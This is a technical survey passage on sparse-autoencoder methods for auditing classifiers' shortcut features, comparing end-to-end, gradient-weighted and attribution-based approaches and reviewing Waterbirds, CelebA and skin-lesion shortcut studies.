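An end-to-end SAE may reproduce the same output through different computations in later layers. Its reconstructions led to very different activations in those layers, and SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different latents. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the version in the last row, whose loss includes the squared error in every later layer. It learned similar latents across seeds and kept the later activations about as close to the originals as an ordinary SAE did.

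Olmo and colleagues cite a related objection from Lee and Heimersheim, who suspect that end-to-end SAEs exploit regions of activation space where the model's activations don't normally fall. The lengths of the reconstructions fit this suspicion. After the first token, reconstructions in layer 6 were on average 31% as long as the original activations for the end-to-end SAE, 56% for the version with later layers and 92% for the ordinary SAE. GPT-2 rescales activations before each block uses them, so a short vector can still produce the right output. If the suspicion is correct, an auditor could find a latent that reliably changes the output through a mechanism the model never uses.

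### Better output without new latents

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained on reconstruction error first and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20–50% of the remaining gap in prediction loss and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training.

Further tests suggest that much of this gain doesn't come from learning features the SAE had missed. Karvonen limited the fine-tuning to a rank-2 change in each of the SAE's weight matrices. Every latent's direction could then move only within the same two-dimensional plane, which leaves little room to learn new features, but the fine-tuning still achieved more than half of the improvement. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the SAE fixed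 and adjust the language model around it. Karvonen found that this also brings much of the gain, although it adds no latents. A lower prediction loss is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary covers more of the features the model uses.

Scores on other tests are mixed. Fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs worse at removing misleading cues from a classifier and TopK SAEs slightly better. Full end-to-end SAEs did clearly worse at this than ordinary ones with similar prediction loss. Karvonen suspects that the order of the data hurts the scores, because the KL term requires running whole passages through the model, so each batch contains many neighbouring tokens. But fine-tuning with batches 16 times as large made little difference. Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end latents may be closer to what the model computes but harder to match to human concepts.

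*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to image classifiers. The method, which is not an SAE, approximates activations from images of one class as sums of a few non-negative concept vectors. Its loss combines reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the classifier's predictions from the original and the reconstructed activations. One test used only images that the classifier got right. With activations rebuilt by CRAFT, an earlier method that uses reconstruction error alone, the classifier still recognised only 40% of the images of trains. With FACE it recognised all of them. Excluding misclassified images leaves out the cases in which a shortcut would have misled the classifier.

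Bhusal and colleagues work mainly at the last layer before the class scores, where matching the classifier's predictions does little to separate one cue from another. Suppose the bird classifier computes its two scores from the final activation $x$ with weight vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$. Its probabilities depend on $x$ only through $(u_1 - u_2)\cdot x$, apart from a constant. One or two latents along $u_1 - u_2$ could therefore reproduce every prediction exactly while merging water, beaks and plumage into a single "waterbird" direction. The reconstruction term in FACE discourages this merging, but the KL term does not penalize it. An auditor who wants a separate water latent should train the SAE at an earlier layer, before the classifier has combined the cues.

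### Weights on directions and on whole activations

For small errors, the KL divergence is approximately a squared error with unequal weights:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x - \hat x)^\top J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) J\,(x-\hat x)$$

Here $p$ is the vector of output probabilities, and $J$ describes how each output score responds to each coordinate of $x$. The matrix between the two errors is the output's curvature, and it corresponds to $M$ in the direction-weighted loss from the first section. Because this matrix varies between activations, an end-to-end loss gives different weights to different activations as well as to different directions.

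| Method | Directions within an activation | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting each loss by gradient length | Equal | Unequal |
| Attribution dictionary learning | Unequal | Unequal |
| Gradient SAE | Unequal in the choice of latents, equal in the loss | Equal |
| End-to-end SAE | Unequal | Unequal |
| Fine-tuning with KL, and FACE | Partly unequal | Partly unequal |

Only the first method is equivalent to changing the sample, so it can't help a weak water component that always appears alongside strong plumage.

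Some recent methods also use curvature, but of the SAE's own loss. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes an SAE whose decoder updates are divided by a matrix that records how strongly latents fire, individually and together. In one language model, this raised the share of latents that ever fired from 21.8% to 62.3%, and the explained variance from 53.5% to 62.2%. The method helps rarely active latents learn faster, as Vafaii and colleagues' frequency correction does, whether or not those latents affect the model's output.

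### Confident answers get little weight

Gradients of the loss have a flaw that matters for shortcuts in particular. Let $s_c$ be the score, or logit, of the correct answer, and let $p$ be the probability the model gives it. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p, \qquad p = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Since $L = -s_c + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = -1 + \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} = p - 1$$

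An answer with 99% confidence gives a derivative of −0.01, and one with 60% confidence gives −0.40. With two classes, the whole gradient $\nabla_x L$ shrinks by the same factor. All else equal, the more confident example gets 1/40 of the weight, or 1/1,600 if the weight is the squared gradient.

A shortcut that works makes the model both confident and right. Suppose water appears in 1,000 images that the classifier gets right with 99% confidence, and dim lighting appears in 100 images that it gets right with 60% confidence. In an ordinary sample, a water latent counts ten times as much in the dictionary's training loss as an equally large dim-lighting latent. With weights of $1-p$, the water images have a total weight of 10 and the dim ones 40, so the dim-lighting latent counts four times as much as the water latent.

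Images on which the shortcut fails have the opposite effect. If the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of only 1% for a waterbird on land, that image has 99 times the weight of one answered correctly with 99% confidence. In a sample of five such images and 95 confidently answered ones, the five would have 84% of the total weight. Loss gradients could then be an excellent way to find the shortcut, as long as the sample contains its failures. There are no failures to find if every waterbird in the sample appears on water, or if the network has memorised the exceptions in its training images and answers those correctly with confidence.

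Weighting by the gradient of a logit avoids the dependence on confidence. The table compares three ways of weighting an example with two classes. The logit margin is the correct answer's score minus the other answer's score.

| Probability of the correct answer | Loss gradient, $1-p$ | Curvature of KL, $p(1-p)$ | Gradient of the logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1 |
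| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1 |

These figures describe the output layer only, since the effect of an activation on the margin can also vary between images.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used a logit in this way only to evaluate SAEs they had already trained. They computed each latent's attribution to the correct token's logit after subtracting the mean of all logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They then measured how evenly the attributions were spread across latents. In all three types of SAE they compared, the attributions were more spread out when more latents were active.

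Logits have the opposite weakness. Raising the margin from 10 to 11 increases the probability of the correct answer by only about 0.00003, yet a logit-based weight counts it as much as a change from 0 to 1, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. For a shortcut audit, this is probably the less harmful weakness, since a cue that barely changes a confident answer may decide the answer when other evidence is missing. An auditor could also use the logit of the predicted class instead of the correct one to see what drove a wrong answer.

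The other methods are less affected than the table suggests. When the gradient is 40 times smaller than usual, a gradient SAE multiplies each latent's value by about 1.06 instead of 3.5, so it works almost like an ordinary TopK SAE on that example, and the example keeps its full weight in the loss. The loss of an end-to-end SAE measures the actual change in the output, which can be large even where the curvature is small. If leaving out water lowers the classifier's confidence from 99% to 50%, the KL divergence is at least 0.6 in either direction. A drop from 60% to 50% gives only about 0.02. So this loss strongly discourages leaving out a shortcut that the answer depends on, but it does little to improve the latent once the answer is nearly right.

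### Saturated, scattered and cancelling effects

A gradient describes only small changes. Suppose 30 background patches each contribute 0.1 to the classifier's evidence for water, and a later layer caps the total at 1. The sum is 3, so a small change to any patch has no effect, and every attribution is zero even though removing all the water would remove the evidence. Taking the gradient of the logit doesn't help, because the cap comes before it. Olmo and colleagues mention a similar limitation. There is evidence that small disturbances around a language model's usual activations have little effect on its output, and in such flat regions the gradient may not show how the model would respond to a larger change.

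Scattered evidence is a problem even without a cap. In the four-feature example, a shortcut spread thinly over many patches ranked last. How low such a feature ranks depends on how the patches are combined. Suppose water raises the waterbird logit by 0.05 in each of 100 patches, for a total of 5, and a beak raises it by 2 in a single patch. Summing absolute attributions ranks water first, 5 to 2. Summing their squares, as a squared error weighted by the gradient would do, ranks the beak first, 4 to 0.25. An end-to-end loss that replaces all patches at once would include water's joint effect of 5.

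In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) look for the patch latents that support a latent of a vision model's summary token. They multiply each patch latent's activation by the gradient along its direction and add up the absolute values over the patches, so that opposite effects in different places don't cancel. Their benchmark for explaining latents wouldn't help the bird auditor much, because it excludes latents with more than 20% of their activation on the background.

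Effects can also cancel between images. If water adds 2 to the waterbird logit, it raises the correct logit for waterbirds on water and lowers it for landbirds on water. Water's average attribution to the correct logit would then be zero on an evenly split test set, making the shortcut look irrelevant. An auditor can avoid this by averaging absolute values, or by always measuring the effect on the waterbird logit.

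Changing which output is used for weighting doesn't help find a feature that is dormant in the sample, because a latent with zero activation on every example also has zero attribution. Braun and colleagues define a functionally important feature as one that helps explain the model's behaviour on its training distribution, and they designed their loss to drop other features. An ordinary SAE trained on the same data might still keep a feature that is active but has no effect on that distribution, so their end-to-end SAE could be the worse choice for auditing how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

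### Choosing latents after training

Attribution has stronger support as a way to choose among existing latents. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares it with scores that rank latents by how their activity varies with a behaviour. The paper uses public SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's language. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that the activity-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

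They also prove that such scores can't, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Suppose all observed activations lie in a plane. We can add a term to the model's response that is zero on the plane but has a nonzero slope in directions leading off it. This changes none of the observations, so every score computed from them stays the same. But an edit that moves an activation off the plane can have an effect of any size, depending on the term we add. Gradients avoid this problem because they are computed from the model itself.

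When Guo and colleagues switched off single latents, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of the cases where it changed. A linear probe, fitted to predict the output from activity along the latent's direction, was right in 17–35% of those cases. This is worse than guessing, partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe used only the last token, and many of the latents were active only on earlier tokens. On new prompts, sets of latents chosen by attribution also had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation or by probe coefficients, for every combination of model and task.

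When Guo and colleagues added a latent's direction at its highest observed activation, gradient attribution predicted the sign of the effect almost every time, but at five times that strength, most predicted effects were off by more than half. They also use the log-probability of the correct answer as the output, and its gradient shrinks with confidence, as derived above. A latent that matters mostly for confident answers would therefore rank low.

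A May 2026 note from Anthropic shows how much a latent's effect can depend on the prompt. Two latents seemed to represent the colour green, judging by the text that activated them and the words they promoted. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent had no effect, but suppressing the second changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". The first latent was connected to later latents for colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when they asked for green's hex value. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) makes a related distinction between similarity in direction, in activity and in effect on the output. It proves that two latents with identical directions may never be active together, and that two latents with unrelated directions may always be active together.

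Anthropic then tested whether information about these connections helps to predict effects. It assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by predicted effect. Only one latent in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, that latent's average position was 0.457 when Opus saw only the texts that activate each latent. It improved to 0.355 when Opus also saw the words each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to. This is a modest result from only ten groups.

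Both studies select latents from a finished dictionary, so they can't recover a feature that has no latent. An auditor can check whether something important is missing by computing the attribution of the reconstruction error, $(x - \hat x)\cdot\nabla_x F$. A large value means that part of the effect lies outside the dictionary, but a small value could come from cancellation. Karvonen notes that the error is often among the most important contributors in analyses of how latents produce an answer.

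The proof by Guo and colleagues is a reason to be wary of sampling training activations by their correlation with a behaviour. Gradients are a better guide, and they can be computed before any SAE exists because they need only a backward pass through the model. But the two green latents show the risk of computing them on narrow data. The colour-code feature has no effect on the model's output for questions about grass, so an SAE trained with relevance weights from those questions alone might never learn it.

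An auditor could limit this danger by drawing half of the activations at random and the other half in proportion to a logit-based score. Every activation would keep at least half its usual chance of being included, so the auditor could restore the original population with weights of at most 2, which add little noise. If the auditor sampled in proportion to a loss-gradient score alone, an example answered with 99% confidence would need 40 times the weight of one answered with 60% confidence.

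## Tests on background shortcuts and other spurious cues

Researchers need a classifier with known shortcuts to test whether a sampling scheme gives a shortcut its own latent. Many use one trained on Waterbirds, and others use one trained on photographs of celebrities or skin lesions.

### Worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues score a Waterbirds classifier by its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of its accuracies on the four groups of bird and background:

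$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g}\; \Pr(\hat y = y \mid \text{group } g)$$

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut because the groups are unequal in size. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes an average that weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. By that measure, a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points.

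How much a classifier relies on the background depends on how it was trained as well as on the dataset. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with standard training, 21.3% with a much stronger penalty on large weights and 6.7% when they stopped training early. Average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 97.3%. When they kept the strong penalty but trained the network to minimise the loss of its worst group, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%. Two Waterbirds classifiers can therefore differ greatly in how much they use water, and a dictionary that lacks a water latent is a more serious failure for the classifier that uses water more.

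A low score is also only indirect evidence of a shortcut, because the birds in the worst group may be harder to recognise for other reasons. The images are composites, so an auditor can check this by pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds.

### What makes a cue spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Machine learning researchers rarely use the term this way. Bell and Wang (2026) coded 287 papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that only 4% relied on a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation, in 44% of the papers, was that it wouldn't generalise to new data. Other objections were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it was harmful (28%) or that a human wouldn't use it (18%).

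Bell and Wang point out that the design of Waterbirds assumes the background is irrelevant to the kind of bird. Whether it is relevant depends on what the classifier is for. In an app that identifies birds in holiday photographs, water is useful evidence because ducks are more common on lakes. In a survey of seabirds that storms have blown inland, the same cue would cause errors on the birds being surveyed. An auditor can use a dictionary and interventions to show that water changes the classifier's answer, but needs to know the classifier's purpose to judge whether it should and to choose the target population to sample from.

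A cue can also be correlated with the label without the model using it. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, treats the correlations a trained model exploits as a subset of those in its data. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports dropping a planned Waterbirds score for dictionaries trained on three vision models (DINOv2, a standard vision transformer and SigLIP) because the models didn't seem to pick up the correlation. In such a model, removing a water latent can't improve accuracy much, however good the dictionary is.

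### Validation images that share the correlation

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 validation images with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set. About 12 of them show a waterbird on land, and a classifier with 60% accuracy on that group gets about 5 wrong, which the auditor could easily dismiss as difficult photographs. If the set had 250 such images, the classifier would get about 100 wrong, and the pattern would be obvious. If every waterbird in the set were on water, the auditor would see none of these errors.

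*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) gives this warning about held-out data in general. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) applies it to methods that look for shortcuts by grouping a model's mistakes. The standard Waterbirds validation set avoids the problem because it is balanced in the same way as the test set, but someone had to know about the background to balance it.

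Collecting more images with the same correlation helps little. The training images do not help either, because Sagawa and colleagues' standard network classified all of them correctly.

### Removing latents that follow the background

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested whether switching off background latents helps CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts that name the classes, so it needs no training on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on that dataset was only 22.4%.

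They trained SAEs with 49,152 latents at every layer of CLIP, some on ImageNet photographs and some on images from the task itself, using patches from the whole image. To choose latents, they needed labels for the shortcut. They split the training images by background, selected every latent whose average activation was higher on one background than on the other by at least some threshold, and set those latents to zero.

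The gain on Waterbirds was small. In the best layer, worst-group accuracy rose to 24.6%, and in seven of the twelve layers it didn't change. Allowing accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4% raised the best result to 36.6%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to classify gender and the misleading cue was blond hair. The method worked better there, raising worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds may become entangled with other features in later layers.

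Their selection rule may be part of the problem. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, 95% of each appear on their usual background, and a latent is 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird. Its average activation is 0.95 on water backgrounds and 0.05 on land backgrounds. The rule would select it as a background latent even though it responds only to the bird. Switching it off would harm the classifier.

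In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing latents on a balanced set. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and trained an SAE on its second-to-last layer, which gives one vector per training image instead of one per patch. They then took 25 labelled images from each of the four groups and measured how strongly each latent correlated with the background. In a balanced set, a latent that responds only to the bird does not correlate with the background.

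Switching off the 1% of latents with the highest correlations raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 83.3% without changing the classifier's weights. Using images of only one kind of bird, on both backgrounds, gave 81.8%. The method did less well with AlexNet, an older network. It raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 41.2%, while retraining the last layer with the same number of labels gave 58.4%.

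This looks like good evidence that a dictionary can separate birds from backgrounds even when the two nearly always occur together in its training sample, but the accuracy figures don't show how cleanly it separated them. Accuracy reached a plateau that lasted until Ahsan and colleagues had switched off more than 70% of the latents, so most latents apparently had little effect on the answer.

Unbalanced samples also cause problems for other audits based on correlation. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON Decomposition*, warn that methods that test one concept at a time flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other. They measure how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for all the other concepts and the outcome. In skin-cancer models with artifacts they had inserted, their method detected the shortcuts, while the older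 methods gave false positives. An auditor still has to list the candidate concepts in advance.

### Auditing the dataset instead of the classifier

Choi and Lim don't need shortcut labels, only the ordinary class labels. They trained an SAE on all of CLIP's tokens, both patches and the summary token, from ImageNet photographs. For each class $y$ and latent $c$, they mask parts of the images and calculate two averages:

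$$N(c,y) = \operatorname{avg}_x \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without } c)}, \qquad S(c,y) = \operatorname{avg}_x \frac{P(y \mid \text{only } c)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here $P$ is CLIP's similarity between the image and the class name, and "without $c$" means hiding the region where the latent is active. A latent that scores high on the average of $N$ and $S$ is treated as part of the class itself, like a turtle's shell. All other latents are context latents, and one counts as a bias for a class if its average activation in that class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for context latents. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches, so a beach latent can count as a bias for that class.

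This test depends on CLIP not using the same shortcut. If CLIP relied on water to recognise a waterbird, hiding the water would lower $P$, and the method could classify water as part of the bird.

On Waterbirds, Choi and Lim used the bias latents to retrieve ten test images for each misleading background, and all of them showed it. This is a fairly easy test, since half of the test images of each kind of bird have that background. On NICO++, a harder benchmark, 73–74% of the retrieved images showed the right cue, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method. The other retrieved images might reflect cues that the dictionary lacks or that CLIP represents poorly.

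Another of their tests, which comes closer to measuring what a dictionary contains, scored the single latent that best predicted each labelled attribute. The F1 score averaged 0.78 for the Waterbirds backgrounds, 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for facial emotions. An SAE trained on ordinary photographs therefore had a usable background latent without any special sampling. Choi and Lim compared these scores with image captions written by other models, but a linear probe on the same activations would have been more informative. The dictionary would be at fault if a probe scored 0.9 on emotions, but CLIP would be the limit if the probe also scored 0.55.

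None of this shows that a particular classifier uses the cues. Choi and Lim also tested 34 ImageNet classifiers and found that, among images with strong class features, accuracy was higher when the bias concept was strong too. The classifiers may rely on the bias concept, or images without it may be unusual in other ways.

### Latents with unexpected influence

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) started from the output instead. They trained SAEs with 30,000 latents on the summary token of CLIP's last layer, again using ImageNet, and computed each latent's attribution to the similarity between image and text. Unlike loss gradients, these attributions don't shrink as confidence grows, because the similarity isn't a loss.

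They first recorded each latent's usual attribution on images that belong to a class. Then, on images from outside the class that CLIP matched to it with high confidence, they flagged latents whose attribution was far above the usual level, typically by more than three standard deviations. People inspected the flagged latents by hand. This procedure needed class labels but no shortcut labels, and it exposed more than 220 failure cases. Some came from visual shortcuts, and others came from text in the image or from words with two meanings, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine).

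Dreyer and colleagues' best evidence that such a latent matters comes from a melanoma classifier. They trained the classifier on the outputs of a CLIP model for skin lesions, and trained an SAE on images of lesions. Two of the most influential latents responded to a red or pink hue in the background, which pushed the classifier toward labeling a lesion harmless. When they added red to the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then trained a new classifier with random variation along the direction of one of these latents, and adding red lowered its melanoma accuracy by only about 5 points.

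This result doesn't depend on the SAE being accurate, because they edited the images directly. But they found the hue only because the dictionary had latents for it. They acknowledge that sampling only summary tokens from the last layer also leaves out anything that CLIP represents only in patch tokens or earlier layers.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, cover more of the network with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to predict the outputs of a network's layers instead of rebuilding its activations. They trained it on both patches and summary tokens. For discovery, they don't need shortcut labels. They calculate how strongly latent $s$ feeds into a later latent $t$ from the dictionary's weights, and multiply this by how often the two are active together:

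$$\hat w_{s\to t} = \Pr(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active})\; w_{s\to t}$$

Switching off the ten most important latents for a class by this measure lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22% on average. Choosing the latents by the unmultiplied weights lowered it only to 48%. The reported improvement over existing methods at removing the Waterbirds shortcut was 11.0%.

The multiplication lets frequency influence the results again after training. If two connections are equally strong, but one is active in a tenth of the images and the other in a thousandth, the rarer one gets a hundredth of the other's weight. An auditor looking for a rare shortcut, such as a watermark, should therefore also look at the weights before multiplication.

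### Relevance without a sparse autoencoder

If a dictionary has no latent for a cue, an auditor can still find the cue through its effect on the output. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) does this by leaving out one of an image's 196 patch tokens at a time and recording how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. It then divides the largest drop from removing a token outside the object by the largest drop from removing one inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside the object. The method needs a box drawn around the object in each image, but no labels for shortcuts.

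On ImageNet images that all three models classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for a model trained with labels and 0.35 for DINO, which has the same architecture but learned without labels. The method also exposed watermarks that strongly affected predictions and, in mammograms, a reliance on areas outside the breast. Some high ratios were misleading. Classes such as "puck" and "ping-pong ball" scored high partly because the objects are tiny, and sometimes the box missed part of the object.

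Removing single tokens is a good way to find a watermark, but it probably works poorly for a background such as water, which is spread over many patches. In the earlier example, water raised the waterbird logit by 0.05 in each of 100 patches. If nothing else affects the answer, the classifier is 99.3% confident. Removing one patch lowers its confidence by about 0.03 percentage points, but removing all 100 lowers it to 50%. A better test for a suspected background cue is therefore to remove the whole background at once.

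Vitry and colleagues use gradients, and their method needs only class labels. It isn't entirely free of dictionaries, since it uses a small set of ten concept vectors per class, which they obtain by factorising activations instead of training an SAE. For each class, they collect images that the classifier assigned to that class, rightly or wrongly, and cut them into patches. They then take a misclassified image with activation $a$ and move the activation a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

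$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

where $d$ is the step size. If the classifier missed a waterbird on land, this step tends to add the sea concept. If it mistook a landbird on water for a waterbird, the step tends to remove the sea concept. Concepts for the bird itself change less consistently. The bias score of a concept is the average of two rates, how often the step adds it to missed members of the class and how often the step removes it from false ones.

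On a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, removing the concepts with high scores raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, although the concepts found matched hair shape and length better than gender, the labelled cue.

Vitry and colleagues say their Waterbirds audit images have the same bias as the training set, but the images came from the validation split, which is balanced in the standard version of the dataset. If they used that version, the classifier had many more chances to fail than it would have had on images with the training set's bias. They acknowledge that the method works best with enough misclassified images, as expected of a method based on loss gradients.

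Vitry and colleagues choose images by predicted class, which is also a crude form of sampling by output. Suppose a balanced set has 100 images in each group, and the classifier labels as waterbirds 95 of the waterbirds on water, 60 of the waterbirds on land, 40 of the landbirds on water and 5 of the landbirds on land. Water appears in half of all the images but in 135 of the 200 labelled as waterbirds, or about two thirds. Selecting by predicted class therefore makes water backgrounds more common in the sample, and this effect grows as the classifier relies more on them. Vitry and colleagues don't compare this with a sample of all images, so it is unclear whether the selection helped them find the background.

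### No direct test of sampling

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained dictionaries on both uniform and relevance-weighted samples of the same classifier's activations and counted how many of the classifier's known shortcuts each dictionary captures. The closest experiments each lack part of this design. Ghosh and colleagues measured the removal of misleading cues under two sampling schemes, but their alternative to random sampling favoured distant activations rather than relevant ones. The Bias in Bios experiment compared general and specialized SAEs on a known shortcut, but the specialized sample was chosen by topic rather than by relevance.

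*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) includes an SAE whose loss gives weight to reward, a score for the quality of a language model's reasoning. Reward describes a whole answer, not the effect of a single activation on the output. It is also confounded with answer length, since the median high-reward answer had 1,211 words and the median low-reward answer had 453. A latent that seems to detect good reasoning could instead respond to long or complete answers.

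Comparing the shortcut studies with one another can't fill the gap, because too much differs between them besides the sample.

| Study | Model | Activations sampled | Shortcut labels | Waterbirds result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP, not fine-tuned | Patches from ImageNet or task images | Yes | Worst group 22.4% → 24.6% |
| Ahsan and colleagues | Fine-tuned ResNet50 | One vector per training image | Yes | Worst group 67.9% → 83.3% |
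| Choi and Lim | CLIP, to audit a dataset | Patches and summary token, ImageNet | No | Cue in all retrieved images |
| Dreyer and colleagues | CLIP, not fine-tuned | Summary token, ImageNet | No | Used other data |
| Vitry and colleagues | Fine-tuned ResNet-18 | Patches from images assigned to each class | No | Worst group 45.9% → 63.8% |

Ahsan and colleagues gained about 15 points and Joseph and colleagues about 2. They used different classifiers, and only Ahsan and colleagues chose their latents on a balanced set, so the difference in gains doesn't show that sampling one vector per image works better than sampling patches.

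Waterbirds is also too easy a test of sampling. Its one known shortcut fills much of every image, and a feature this common and large should get a latent under almost any sampling scheme. The schemes are more likely to differ on small or rare cues. A useful test would need many such cues, because a dictionary tested on one cue can score only zero or 100%. Dreyer and colleagues used a suitable list of 50 misleading cues that other researchers had documented in ImageNet, but they used it to test how easily CLIP is fooled, not to count how many of the cues had a latent.

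Most of these studies also report the cues they found but say little about the cues they missed. A method that starts from latents cannot flag a shortcut that has no latent. The only sign of the shortcut may be a disappointing result, such as the lack of improvement in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds that Joseph and colleagues saw at seven CLIP layers. Those dictionaries may have lacked a separate latent for the background, or the selection rule may have picked bird latents along with background ones. Comparing a linear probe for the background with the best single latent at each of those layers would help distinguish these explanations.
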